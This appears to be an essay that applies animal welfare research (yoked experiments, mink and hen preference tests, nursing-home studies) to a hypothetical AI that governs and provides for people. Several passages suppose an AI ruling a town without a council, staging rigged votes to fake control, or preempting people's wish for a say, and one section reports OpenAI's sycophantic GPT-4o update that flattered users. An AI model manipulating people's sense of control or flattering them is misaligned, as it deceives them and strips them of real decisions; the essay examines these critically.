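Neither how our ancestors lived nor how people live when an AI takes over is a sensible standard for normal human behaviour. An AI using the first would return everyone to hunting and gathering, and one using the second would preserve whatever people were already doing. If an AI had recorded normal behaviour in rural England in 1750 and provided for it ever since, the English would be well equipped for farming but have no trade unions. People there have since changed how they work, marry, worship and govern themselves several times, so a list of normal human activities would have to include replacing old activities with new ones.

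One could object that this proves less than it seems to, because most of the people who lived through those changes had no say in them, and for much of history people have normally obeyed rulers they didn't choose. How often humans have shared in such decisions can't show that they ought to. But the objection applies equally to the standard itself, which treats a species' usual behaviour as a guide to what its members are owed. That may be a tolerable shortcut for chickens, but applied to humans it would make past oppression an argument for more oppression.

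### A town that passes both tests

In a hypothetical town of ten thousand people, an AI provides food, housing, medicine and protection from crime. It also makes all the rules, and there is no council. Last year it closed the river to swimmers, moved the secondary school and decided how many newcomers to admit. Residents choose their own work, meals, friends and hobbies, and the AI usually agrees if someone asks for a larger kitchen or a different doctor.

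The AI easily meets the Five Freedoms. Everyone eats well, and the homes are comfortable. About 300 residents have chronic pain, but the AI diagnosed them quickly and gives them the best available treatment, which is all the provision on pain and disease requires. Each resident has plenty of space, access to workshops, sports pitches and halls, and the company of 9,999 other people. Crime is rare, and the AI is kind to the bereaved.

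The Five Domains take longer to apply because each resident needs a separate assessment. One resident is a fifty-year-old furniture maker who used to swim in the river.

| Condition | What the assessor observes | Mental state inferred | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Varied meals, often cooked with friends | Pleasure in eating | A | +++ |
| Physical environment | A quiet flat that gets stuffy in August | Comfort, slight discomfort | B | ++ |
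| Health | Well-controlled asthma, regular cycling | Vigour, occasional breathlessness | B | ++ |
| Behavioural interactions | Her own workshop, a choir, long talks with the AI, no more swimming | Interest, affection, a sense of control, mild frustration | B | +++ |

The AI would also score well as company. Mellor and colleagues do allow a rough numerical aid for assessing friendly contact between keeper and animal, with up to three points each for frequency, variety, duration and form. An AI that talks to her every day, about anything she likes, for as long as she likes and in the tone she prefers, would get the full twelve. An assessor could fairly rate her life as "a good life" on the council's scale.

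The swimming ban appears in the table only as a mild frustration. If an elected council had closed the river after a public meeting where she spoke against the closure and lost, she would miss her swim just as much and the grade would still be B. Her other grades might rise or fall slightly, depending on whether she enjoyed the meeting. So a town whose residents govern themselves could get the same grades as one whose residents decide nothing of public importance.

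Part of the reason is that "welfare assessment concerns individual animals", as the council writes in The Poultry Site's *FAWC Report On Farm Welfare*. An assessor can examine each of the 10,000 residents and count how many are in difficulty without having to record who decides about the river.

A defender of the Domains can answer some of this well. Frustration, anger and helplessness are all on Mellor's list, so if people hated having no say, their grades would fall. Littlewood and her co-authors also want animals to have real control over outcomes that matter to them, and to be able to influence or avoid interactions with people. If most residents cared a great deal about the rules, the town would rightly fail. The example therefore depends on residents being mostly content, and one can reasonably doubt that 10,000 real people would be.

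But the grades would fall because of how the residents felt, and an AI could change how they felt without giving up any power. If 1,000 residents were angry about the river, it could let the town vote, or it could build a swimming pool. The two responses would earn the same grade if both ended the anger.

The AI might do better still by acting before people want a say. Brambell distinguished between confinement that keeps an urge from arising and confinement that stops an animal from acting on it. A hen in a battery cage never gets the urge to brood because someone takes her eggs away, while a cockerel in a low cage has the urge to crow but cannot stand up to do it properly. Brambell expected the cockerel to suffer much more. By the same reasoning, an AI that lets people debate the river and then overrules them would cause more distress than one that keeps them from ever thinking of it as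 a public question. An assessor who followed either standard would have to rate the second AI higher.

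## Control, choice and challenge beyond provision

A keeper can supply everything an animal needs and still leave it with nothing to decide or do. Littlewood and her co-authors tried to prevent this in their 2026 revision by asking keepers to provide choices as well as food and shelter. But the animal may also lack control or challenge, and a keeper can supply any one of the three without the others. Choice means having at least two options one can really take. Control means that what happens depends on what one does. A challenge is a task that takes effort or skill.

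An animal can have choice, control or challenge without having all three. A hen with two identical troughs can choose between them, but it gets the same feed from either. A rat that gets food only by pressing a lever controls when it eats, but it can hardly decline to press. A dog on a treadmill has a challenge, but its owner decides whether it runs and when it stops.

Keepers usually supply control, choice and challenge together as enrichment, changes to a captive environment that give the animal more to do or choose. In *A comparison of behavioral profiles among five enrichment items* (2005), Swaisgood, White and colleagues gave 14 giant pandas three objects to handle and two feeding devices. All five had similar benefits, making the pandas' behaviour more varied and reducing stereotypy, which is repetitive behaviour without apparent function, such as pacing. The pandas had no favourite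 item, although each prompted its own pattern of behaviour.

This helps zoos, which don't have to find the one right toy, but it doesn't explain why enrichment works. A panda at a feeding device has something difficult to do, gets food through its own efforts, and can walk away if it likes. The benefit might come from any of these or from the food itself.

### Identical provisions, different control

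To find out whether control matters in itself, experimenters have to keep everything else the same, usually with a yoked design. Two animals live in identical cages, each with a lever. When the first animal, called the master, presses its lever, both animals get a food pellet at the same moment. The second animal, called the yoked animal, has a lever that does nothing. If the two later behave differently, the amount of food cannot be the reason.

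In *Control and early socioemotional development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) applied this design to infant rhesus monkeys. The masters could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. The yoked monkeys had the same devices, but theirs did not work, and they received supplies whenever a master earned some. When the experimenters later showed them a mechanical toy robot, the masters were less afraid of it than the yoked monkeys and explored more. The robot had nothing to do with the feeding devices, so control in one part of the monkeys' lives seems to have made them more confident in another.

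Mineka and colleagues raised 20 infant monkeys in five groups of four, and only two of the groups were masters. Monkeys that grow up together affect one another, so one bold infant may have emboldened the other three in its group. The eight masters are therefore closer to two independent cases than to eight.

*Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) describes a similar experiment with 12 infants, who had access to treats for 12 weeks from their second month. The masters pressed their levers more than the yoked infants did. But the two groups did not differ in their baseline level of cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, so control over treats apparently did not reduce everyday stress by that measure.

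A yoked design also leaves two explanations open. One is predictability. A master animal knows when a pellet is coming because it has just pressed the lever, while the yoked animal is surprised every time. Perhaps a bell before each delivery would help the yoked animal as much as a working lever.

*Control, warning signals and distress in infancy* suggests that warning babies of something potentially frightening is not as good as giving them control over it. In one experiment, with 66 one-year-olds, having control over the stimulus made both boys and girls readier to approach it, and made the boys less afraid. A signal that the stimulus was about to start did not make either sex readier to approach, and it made the girls more afraid. In a second experiment, with 120 babies aged 6, 9 or 12 months, control reduced fussing and crying only in the 12-month-olds. The differences between boys and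 girls are hard to explain and may not hold up.

The other explanation is timing. The master presses when it is hungry, but the yoked animal gets its pellet at the same moment and may be asleep, so the same pellets are worth more to the master. A keeper who could predict exactly when the yoked animal would want a pellet could remove this disadvantage without giving it control over anything. A superintelligent AI might do the same for people, for example by having tea ready whenever someone was about to want it. The yoked experiments don't show that people who lived like this would feel any worse than people who had to ask.

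### Open doors and learned tasks

An unlocked door is one of the simplest choices a zoo can give an animal. Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005), in *Enclosure choice and well‐being in giant pandas*, compared four pandas' behavior and stress hormones when they were confined to their exhibit and when they could also go into bedrooms that visitors couldn't see. With the doors open, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less cortisol in their urine, although they were active for just as long.

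The bedrooms themselves may have helped, since they offered more space and some privacy. But according to the British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, the pandas benefited even when they chose to stay outside. That suggests having the option helped them when they weren't using it, perhaps because they knew they could go inside. Alternatively, time in a bedroom may have calmed a panda for hours afterwards. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing whether pandas still benefit from an open door they never use.

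*Issues of choice and control* (2006) reports a similar response in two sibling polar bears at a city zoo, which performed fewer stereotypies and played together more when they could go into their indoor dens. The article acknowledges that the sample is very small, but takes the result as further support for the link between control and welfare. This is fair as long as the results from two bears and four pandas are not generalized to all captive animals.

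Challenge has been studied less. In the most interesting experiment, Hagen and Broom (2004), in *Emotional reactions to learning in cattle*, tested whether cattle react to their own success as well as to the reward that follows. An earlier report of the experiment, *Emotion and successful learning in cattle*, describes 12 Holstein-Friesian heifers in matched pairs, aged 7 to 12 months. Over 14 days, one heifer in each pair learned to press a panel that opened a gate to food. Her partner's gate opened by itself after as long as the first heifer had taken to open hers.

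Both heifers therefore got the same food after the same wait. Yet according to a summary by the Prairie Swine Centre, when the learners improved at the task, their hearts beat faster than their partners' and they moved more vigorously towards the food. A fast heartbeat only shows excitement, and a frightened animal's heart also races. The hurry towards the food makes fear less likely, but the learners may have been excited because they had begun to expect the food with more confidence, rather than because they were pleased with themselves.

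In *Autonomic reactions indicating positive affect during acoustic reward learning in domestic pigs*, Zebunke, Langbein and colleagues (2011) also treat changes in pigs' heart rates as possible signs of good feeling. They start from the idea that an animal enjoys succeeding at a mental challenge. If that is right, keepers need to continue providing new challenges, because the heifers reacted when they were getting better at the task, and a heifer that has mastered opening a gate can't get any better at it.

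### Working for free food

Animals sometimes work for food they could have for nothing, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Allen Neuringer published experiments on this in 1969. According to a summary in the Refinement Database, a collection of research on the care of laboratory animals, pigeons pecked a disk for grain while identical grain was freely available, and rats pressed a lever for pellets when they also had free ones.

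If these animals had cared only about food, the pecking and pressing would have been wasted effort. Neuringer thought that producing food could be a motive in itself. Alternatively, an animal may be checking whether the lever still works, in case the free supply runs out. A gardener who grows tomatoes she could buy for less may have either motive, or both.

Contrafreeloading must have limits. A starving pigeon would presumably take the free grain first, and one that had to peck a thousand times for each grain would probably give up. If curiosity is part of the motive, an animal might also stop once it had nothing left to learn about the lever. The behaviour is therefore best understood as a preference for a moderate amount of work in an animal that is safe from hunger.

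Neuringer's rats pressed the lever for food even though they had free pellets in front of them, so an AI keeper would be wrong to conclude from the finding that humans should have to earn their meals. The human equivalent would be a guaranteed income, with interesting work available to anyone who wanted it and people free to turn it down.

### The nursing-home experiments

The best-known experiment on control among people in care took place in 1973 at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many residents were frail partly because they had hardly any decisions to make, and that some of this frailty was reversible.

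The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes how the experimenters picked two floors with similar residents and randomly decided which floor would get which treatment. The administrator then held a meeting on each floor. She told the fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, who also got plants, but the staff looked after the plants for them.

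Langer and Rodin found, using questionnaires and measures of behaviour, that the fourth-floor residents became more alert, took part in more activities and had a better general sense of well-being. Both floors received plants but only the fourth floor was responsible for them, which makes the study a little like a yoked experiment. But the two floors also heard very different speeches, so nobody can tell how much the plants or the choices contributed. The second floor may even have done worse because its residents had just heard that other people would take care of everything. The evidence on happiness is also limited, because the World Database of Happiness records answers from only 45 residents and a non-response rate of 51%.

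A follow-up 18 months later made the experiment famous. By then, 7 of the 47 residents in the group with responsibility for their plants had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). This seemed to mean that caring for a houseplant and making a few decisions could halve the death rate.

However, the researchers had made a statistical error. They originally reported a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would typically produce, and one that high is very unlikely to be a fluke. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall quotes the correction that appeared a year later, which lowered the figure to 1.73 and included a call for "a more cautious interpretation of the mortality findings". In a message to other psychology teachers, the psychologist Christopher Green (2014) gives the corrected figure as 1.74, with a p-value of about 0.08.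 So if responsibility made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in 12 such experiments.

Twenty deaths are too few to show whether the treatment saved several lives or none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that it had no true effect on mortality. The more serious problem he points out is that the experimenters assigned whole floors rather than individuals. He suggests that fitter people might live higher up because they can manage the stairs, or that one floor might have kinder staff. The experimenters' choice of similar floors would have reduced this risk without removing it, and the floor that did better was the higher one. Because the p-value treats all 91 residents as independent cases, it probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

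Few people seem to have noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes. Coyne also thinks that changes in health-related behaviour could explain why residents do better with plants. Watering a plant gives a resident some exercise, whether or not she feels in control.

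Later experiments were better designed in some respects but no larger. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes 40 residents of an Ohio nursing home in three groups. One group heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder, another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and the third was a control group. Having a control group makes it possible to tell whether one message helps or the other harms, which Langer and Rodin's design did not allow. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14. *The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* (2009) reports an experiment that assigned residents individually, which addresses Hall's main complaint, but each group had only ten people. Experiments with groups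 this small could not settle whether control prolongs life.

Larger studies that only follow people over time have a different weakness, which is that illness can reduce both people's sense of control and their chances of survival. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* reports that older people who felt more in control of their lives were less likely to die over the next 11 years. But a man with failing lungs has good reason to feel less in control than his healthy neighbour, and he is also more likely to die first.

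Even so, the practical advice may be right. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) still cites Langer and Rodin's experiment as having shown health benefits, and describes a care home that let residents decide things like when to get up and have breakfast. Adverse health events fell after another reorganisation, which made a home's layout and routine less like an institution's. Either change could be worth making without lengthening anyone's life. Letting an old woman have breakfast at ten takes very little effort, and is worth doing if it makes her more cheerful. The same would be true for an AI that looked after people, which could offer such choices with even less effort.

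However, an AI should be careful about taking such control away. A resident who has arranged her own days for a year may end up unhappier after losing that control than if she had never been offered it. A keeper who introduces choices as a trial, or only for as long as they are convenient, therefore risks leaving her worse off.

### Real control and staged control

Keepers or researchers arranged almost everything in these experiments. Mineka and her colleagues installed the feeding devices, and a zookeeper unlocked the pandas' door. But the control was real, because the treat came when the monkey worked the device and not otherwise. An AI could also give people fake control, by making them think an outcome depends on what they do when it doesn't. It might hold a vote on whether to reopen a river for swimming, announce that 600 people were in favour and 400 against, and then reopen the river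 because it had already planned to.

Whether control is real and whether someone believes in it are separate questions, so there are four possible cases.

| | She believes she has control | She believes she has none |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on what she does | A lever that works | A fair vote that she thinks is rigged |
| The result does not depend on what she does | A rigged vote that she thinks is fair | A lever that she knows is dead |

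The yoked experiments compared animals whose levers worked (the masters) with yoked animals whose levers did nothing. Presumably the masters came to expect that pressing would work and the yoked animals did not. The groups therefore differed in both actual control and the expectation of control, and either could explain the difference in fear. Separating the two would require a group that had no control but believed it did, which none of these experiments included. The nursing-home studies could not have separated them either, because the residents who were told they were responsible also got real choices.

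If anything, the panda findings suggest that believing it has control largely determines how an animal feels, at least from moment to moment. Suppose a keeper had locked the bedroom door for an hour while a panda slept at the other end of the exhibit, and unlocked it before the panda woke. It is hard to see how this could have raised the panda's cortisol. An AI that only wanted people to be calm and cheerful might conclude that their control can be fake as long as nobody tries to use it when it is unavailable.

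But simple fakes do not work for long. The yoked monkeys had devices that looked just like the masters', but an animal soon learns when a lever does nothing. To stay convincing, a fake control has to respond whenever someone uses it, and for simple things this makes it real. If a button brings tea whenever a woman presses it and never when she doesn't, she controls the tea, even if the AI regards the button as a toy. Shared control over laws and public decisions is the easiest kind to fake, because cause and effect are harder to trace. One person in an election of 1,000 people can't tell whether her vote made a difference, or whether the AI counted it at all.

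Challenges are harder to fake. A crossword is no less difficult because somebody composed it as a challenge, and a person who solves it really has solved it. An AI could fill people's lives with puzzles, sports and mountain paths of the right difficulty, and the heifer experiment gives some reason to think people would enjoy getting better at them. The AI would cheat them only if it secretly gave them the answers or let them win. A common worry is that life under a superintelligent AI would be dull because there would be nothing left to do. The AI could surely give people things to do, but it could not so easily give them work that needed doing. If it can cure a disease in an afternoon, a medical student who spends ten years on the cure is taking on a challenge, like a crossword, rather than doing something other people need from her.

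Fake control also has a practical drawback, because people learn from what happens when they act. If residents believe they are running a water treatment plant while the AI ignores their instructions and runs it properly, they will learn nothing true about water treatment and may well form false beliefs about it. If the AI ever stopped, they would have to run the plant without knowing how. Real control, including the chance to make mistakes, leaves people better able to cope without the AI.

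The other objection is that most people care about more than their own feelings. Imagine a chess player who wins tournaments for 20 years and then learns that her opponents were paid to lose. She will probably be distressed, and a person who counts only feelings will say that the discovery harmed her and she would have been better off never knowing. She would probably say that she is upset because the wins were worthless all along, and that the discovery only revealed this. Measuring her cortisol could not settle the disagreement, since both views are consistent with normal levels throughout the 20 years. Humans can hold and defend a view about this, and most would want their keeper to respect it, so the fact that nobody had noticed would not by itself justify an AI in faking their choices.

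These experiments support giving people in care real control over ordinary things like meals, doors and daily timetables, and something difficult to do if they want it. But they involve only very small kinds of control. The furniture maker in the hypothetical town, with her workshop and her choice of work and friends, already has more control than any panda or nursing-home resident in these studies. The experiments don't show whether she would be happier with a vote on the river as well.

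## Preference tests and what a keeper can learn without asking

The Brambell committee advised farmers against one kind of wire floor for battery cages, presumably because its members thought hens would find it uncomfortable. In 1973, Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors, and the hens chose the kind the committee had advised against. In a preference test like this one, researchers infer what an animal wants from what it chooses or works for, so a keeper can correct a well-meant guess without sharing a language with the animal.

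A simple choice does not show how much an animal cares, because a hen may pick one floor over another even if she finds both good or both bad. One way to find out is to make the animal give something up. The zoologist Marian Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred a large cage to a small one and a grass floor to a wire one. When she set the two preferences against each other, the hens entered the small cage with grass. Dawkins (1981) reports in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* that, to reach litter, some hens even entered cages where they could hardly turn round.

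### Raising the price

Experimenters can measure the strength of a preference more finely by making the animal work for a resource, for example by pressing a lever or pushing a heavy door, and then making the work harder. If the animal keeps working, it presumably wants the resource badly. Economists use the same idea to separate necessities from luxuries. People keep buying bread when its price rises, but many decide not to buy a car when car prices rise.

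The usual measure is the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in consumption divided by the percentage change in price. For large changes it is better to use logarithms:

E = (ln Q₂ − ln Q₁) / (ln P₂ − ln P₁)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the old and new work requirements, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the animal takes under each. Suppose a rat visits a food compartment and a toy compartment each 20 times a day, and the experimenter then doubles the lever presses required for a visit from 10 to 20.

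| Price of a visit | Food visits | Presses for food | Toy visits | Presses for toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 presses | 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 presses | 18 | 360 | 5 | 100 |

The elasticity is about −0.15 for food and −2 for toys. A value between 0 and −1 means that the animal does more total work when each visit requires more work, so demand is inelastic and the resource looks like a necessity. Below −1, the animal does less total work, as the rat does for toys, and the resource looks like a luxury. When each visit required less work, the rat visited both compartments equally often, so counting visits alone would have missed the difference.

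### What mink pay to swim

The best-known use of this method is a study of American mink, which fur farms keep in wire cages less than a metre long. Wild mink hunt on land and in water. Opponents of fur farming said the cages must frustrate them, while the industry pointed to the animals' excellent health and breeding success. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tried to settle the matter by testing what the mink would work to get.

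*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes eight males and eight females, each living alone in a farm cage with seven further compartments. One compartment led to a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a raised platform, a box of hay for nesting, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and new objects, such as traffic cones, that changed daily. The last was empty, in case the mink simply wanted more room. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a door, which the experimenters loaded with weights from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight on for a week.

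Besides elasticity, Mason and her colleagues calculated the heaviest weight each mink would push to reach a resource, the total work it did, and its consumer surplus, which is how much more weight it would have pushed than it had to. The pool came first on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay, which came second. The mink came from a line that farmers had bred in captivity for more than seventy generations.

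The experimenters then blocked the doors to four resources in turn, for 24 hours each, and measured cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink could not reach the pool and by 50% when they could not reach food. It did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment. In the manuscript, the experimenters call the responses to losing the pool and losing food indistinguishable, but they also give a test statistic of 2.47 for the difference, which would normally count as significant with 14 animals. One of those statements must be a mistake, but it does not affect the comparison between the pool and the hay.

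A later account puts the value of the pool even closer to that of food. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes a version of the experiment with doors of up to 3 kilograms and food in a separate compartment for comparison. The most a mink would push averaged 2,062 grams for food, 2,000 for the pool and only about 1,300 for toys or tunnels.

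The same review shows why the time an animal spends on an activity is a poor measure of its value to the animal. In one large aviary, young female mink swam for an average of about two minutes a day, and young males for less than one. An AI that ranked activities by time spent would put swimming near the bottom for mink, and it would probably rank phoning one's mother just as low for people.

### Where choices mislead

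A preference test can rank only the options the experimenter thought of. Nielsen and colleagues report that mink offered both a running wheel and water worked equally hard for each, so the pool might have tied for first in the 2001 study if a wheel had been available. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) was surprised to find that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen, perhaps because they did not find the two very different. They did prefer an outdoor run to the cage. If she had stopped after testing the pen, a farmer could have cited her results as evidence that hens do not mind cages.

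The results also depend on how preference is measured. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, made hens work for their surroundings and found that litter was a low priority compared with a larger cage, the reverse of Dawkins's ranking. As the doors grew heavier, the mink came less often but stayed longer, so counting visits alone could understate how much they valued what was behind the doors. Similarly, a woman who starts shopping weekly instead of daily because the bus fare has gone up may eat as much bread as before.

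Animals may also respond to whatever is in front of them. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) discusses an experiment in which mink sometimes had to choose without seeing the options. In those cases their demand for toys fell, but their demand for water apparently did not, which suggests that the wish to swim is more than a passing impulse. Even a lasting wish can be bad for the animal. Dogs, for example, will eat chocolate whenever they can, although it is poisonous to them.

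Past experience is harder to deal with. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* reports that hens' choices between the cage and the run depended strongly on where they had lived before. Hens from battery cages came to prefer the run only after they got used to it, so a keeper who tested them on the first morning would have learned mainly that they were nervous.

This is close to what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A man who has spent thirty years in prison may also say he would rather stay. His preference is real, and it would be cruel to put him out on the street the next day. But it is poor evidence that prison suits him, because he might have come to say the same of almost any place he could not leave. People also adjust to limits in ways that nobody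 needs to correct, as when someone who can't afford to travel comes to love the hills near her home. One reasonable test is whether the preference would last after a fair trial of the alternative, as the hens' preference for the cage did not.

Mink show the difficulty with this test. Vinke and colleagues argue that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that mink come to want the water by trying it, much as rodents become keen on running wheels once they have used one. In most of the studies they reviewed, mink that had never had a bath paced no more than mink that had one. If this is right, the trial itself causes the frustration, and a farmer does the mink no harm by never providing a pool.

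Fur-trade bodies funded that review, although Jonathan Cooper, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the 2001 experiment. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits, and later evidence is mixed. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which mink raised with a pool spent 10% of their active time on stereotypies, compared with 29% for mink raised without one. They also cite studies that found no difference. They conclude that mink value open water, but leave open whether mink need to swim or mainly find the water interesting to explore.

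Even if the argument is right about mink, it would be dangerous as a general rule. People who have never learned to read do not miss particular novels, so by the same reasoning an AI could leave a generation illiterate without wronging them. Most of us think a child who never learns to read has lost a great deal, whether or not she feels the loss, and that is one reason to be careful about how far we apply the argument even to mink.

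### Checking choices against mood and hormones

Since choices can mislead, scientists compare them with other signs of an animal's welfare. People in low spirits tend to expect the worst, and a judgement-bias test looks for the same tendency in animals. An experimenter teaches a rat that pressing a lever brings food after a high tone but an unpleasant noise after a low one, then plays a tone halfway between the two. Whether the rat presses shows whether it treats the unclear tone as good or bad news. If animals that live with some resource press more often than similar animals without it, that suggests the resource has improved their general mood, and not just attracted them for a moment.

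This approach could help with the question about mink, because it does not require an animal to have experienced what it lacks. Experimenters could raise one group with water and another without, and compare their responses to the middle tone. But the test has weaknesses. A hungry rat may press because it wants food more, not because it is cheerful, and an animal that hears the middle tone often enough will learn what it leads to.

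Hormones are quicker to measure but no easier to interpret. Cortisol rises with exertion as well as distress, and in the 2001 experiment the mink whose cortisol rose most after losing the pool also tended to become the most active. Vinke and colleagues add that mink like to drink from a bath, so some may have been thirsty, and that a blocked door might annoy an animal regardless of what is behind it. Annoyance at a blocked door is unlikely to explain the 2001 result, since blocking the way to the hay or the empty compartment had no such effect. However, a later study by Warburton and Mason found no significant hormonal response to losing the bath, even though the mink scrabbled to get to it.

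In another study, the mink's hormonal response peaked in the second week without water and then declined. They might have stopped minding by then, or they might have given up. A keeper who sees only that stress hormones have returned to normal cannot tell which happened. An AI monitoring people after taking something away from them would have the same problem, except that it could ask them.

### Clicks and thumbs

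Companies already serve billions of people largely without asking them what they want. Social media companies choose what to show next based on what users have clicked on, replied to or lingered over. Economists use "revealed preferences" for wants inferred from behaviour and "stated preferences" for wants that people report.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports an experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and with an exploratory ranking based on what users said they wanted. Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also favoured angry tweets, and its selection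 left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

Engagement was therefore a somewhat useful signal, since the algorithm did very slightly better than no ranking at all. It was misleading for politics in particular, where people often reply to tweets they wish they had not seen. An average over all tweets would have hidden this, and a company that looked only at engagement would have taken the angry replies as a sign of success.

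Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the platforms for ranking by engagement. When asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, they picked better sources and thought the result more satisfying. The study excluded people without such a gap, so it can't show how common the gap is in general, although only four of the 38 otherwise eligible survey respondents lacked one. It is also easier to choose a worthy feed for somebody else, so what people say they want is not automatically truer than what they do.

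An AI assistant can mislead its maker in the same way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

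Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had a measurement to support this, and the company went ahead because the users' response was good. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

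A thumbs-up is partly speech, since the user presses it to give a verdict. But that verdict covers only whether a single reply was good, and OpenAI needed to know whether people wanted an assistant that agreed with them about everything. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up and still say, if asked, that she wants honest advice. The mink's doors had the same limitation, since mink could use them to show how much they wanted a tunnel but not whether they wanted a running wheel, which was not offered.

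### Ants and their human helpers

In all these cases the chooser could at least recognise the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a helper with options that those it serves cannot conceive of. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it, and tells the story as a series of memoirs by these humans.

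In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and they do both well. But the ants have no concept of medicine and never asked for it, so when a disease arrives, the humans let colony after colony die. In the second, the humans may act more freely and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill more of them. In the fifth, they understand the disease but may do only things that ants would recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from its nest but may not give it an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse again.

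In the seventh memoir, the most relevant to preferences, the humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council has given up talking to the ants and instead interprets their behaviour. After some controversy, it has decided that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at a faster pace. An engineer is building the spaceship.

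Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. More evidence would not help. Even if the council ran Mason's experiment with ants, using the heaviest doors they could push, and learned exactly how much they value sugar, it would be no closer to knowing whether they would want to board the spaceship. The council could instead try to give them as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but Conitzer points out that this would reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants.

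How far this applies to humans depends on how far beyond us the AI is. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could understand anything that matters, given enough effort and help, and so could still contribute usefully to decisions. He is not confident of this, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it.

People can have a useful preference about an option without fully understanding it. A patient who knows no pharmacology can decide about a drug if her doctor tells her that it will probably give her two more years and make her feel sick on most mornings. An AI could often do the same by describing an incomprehensible method in terms of results people care about. This fails when nobody can picture the result, such as a new kind of experience. Even then, humans, unlike the ants, can have preferences about the gap in understanding.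 They can tell the AI to leave alone whatever it cannot explain to them, and then make an exception for medicines. A similar rule killed the ants in the fifth memoir because they could not ask for the exception.

### What asking adds

The furniture maker in the hypothetical town used to swim in the river before the AI closed it. Suppose the AI built a pool and saw her go twice a week. It would probably conclude that the pool was a good substitute. She might disagree, because she swam in the river with her brother and the pool only keeps her fit. Her visits would look the same either way. If she explained her reasons, the AI would learn what else might replace the river and what would not, including in situations that have never come up.

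A person can also refuse to take part. In a demand test, an animal that will not push the door has a low demand for whatever is behind it. But a father who refuses to work extra hours so that his daughter can see a doctor may want the doctor more than anything, and refuse because he thinks no child's treatment should depend on it. Parents asked which of their two children should get the better school may decline to answer. An experimenter who recorded these refusals as weak preferences would misunderstand them.

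Asking people what they want gives them the power to decide as well as giving their keeper information. A very capable AI might predict their answers and reasons so well that it wouldn't need to ask for the information. But if it operated on a patient without asking her, it would do so without her consent, even if it had correctly predicted that she would agree and why. Similarly, a man who knows his girlfriend would agree to marry him isn't engaged until she does.

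Finally, people can object to the question. In Hughes and Black's test, hens could show which floor they preferred but not what they thought of living in a cage. To learn that, someone had to think of offering them a run. A person given the same choice of floors can ask why she is in a cage, even if the keeper has never considered letting her out.

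## Why some species thrive in captivity and others decline

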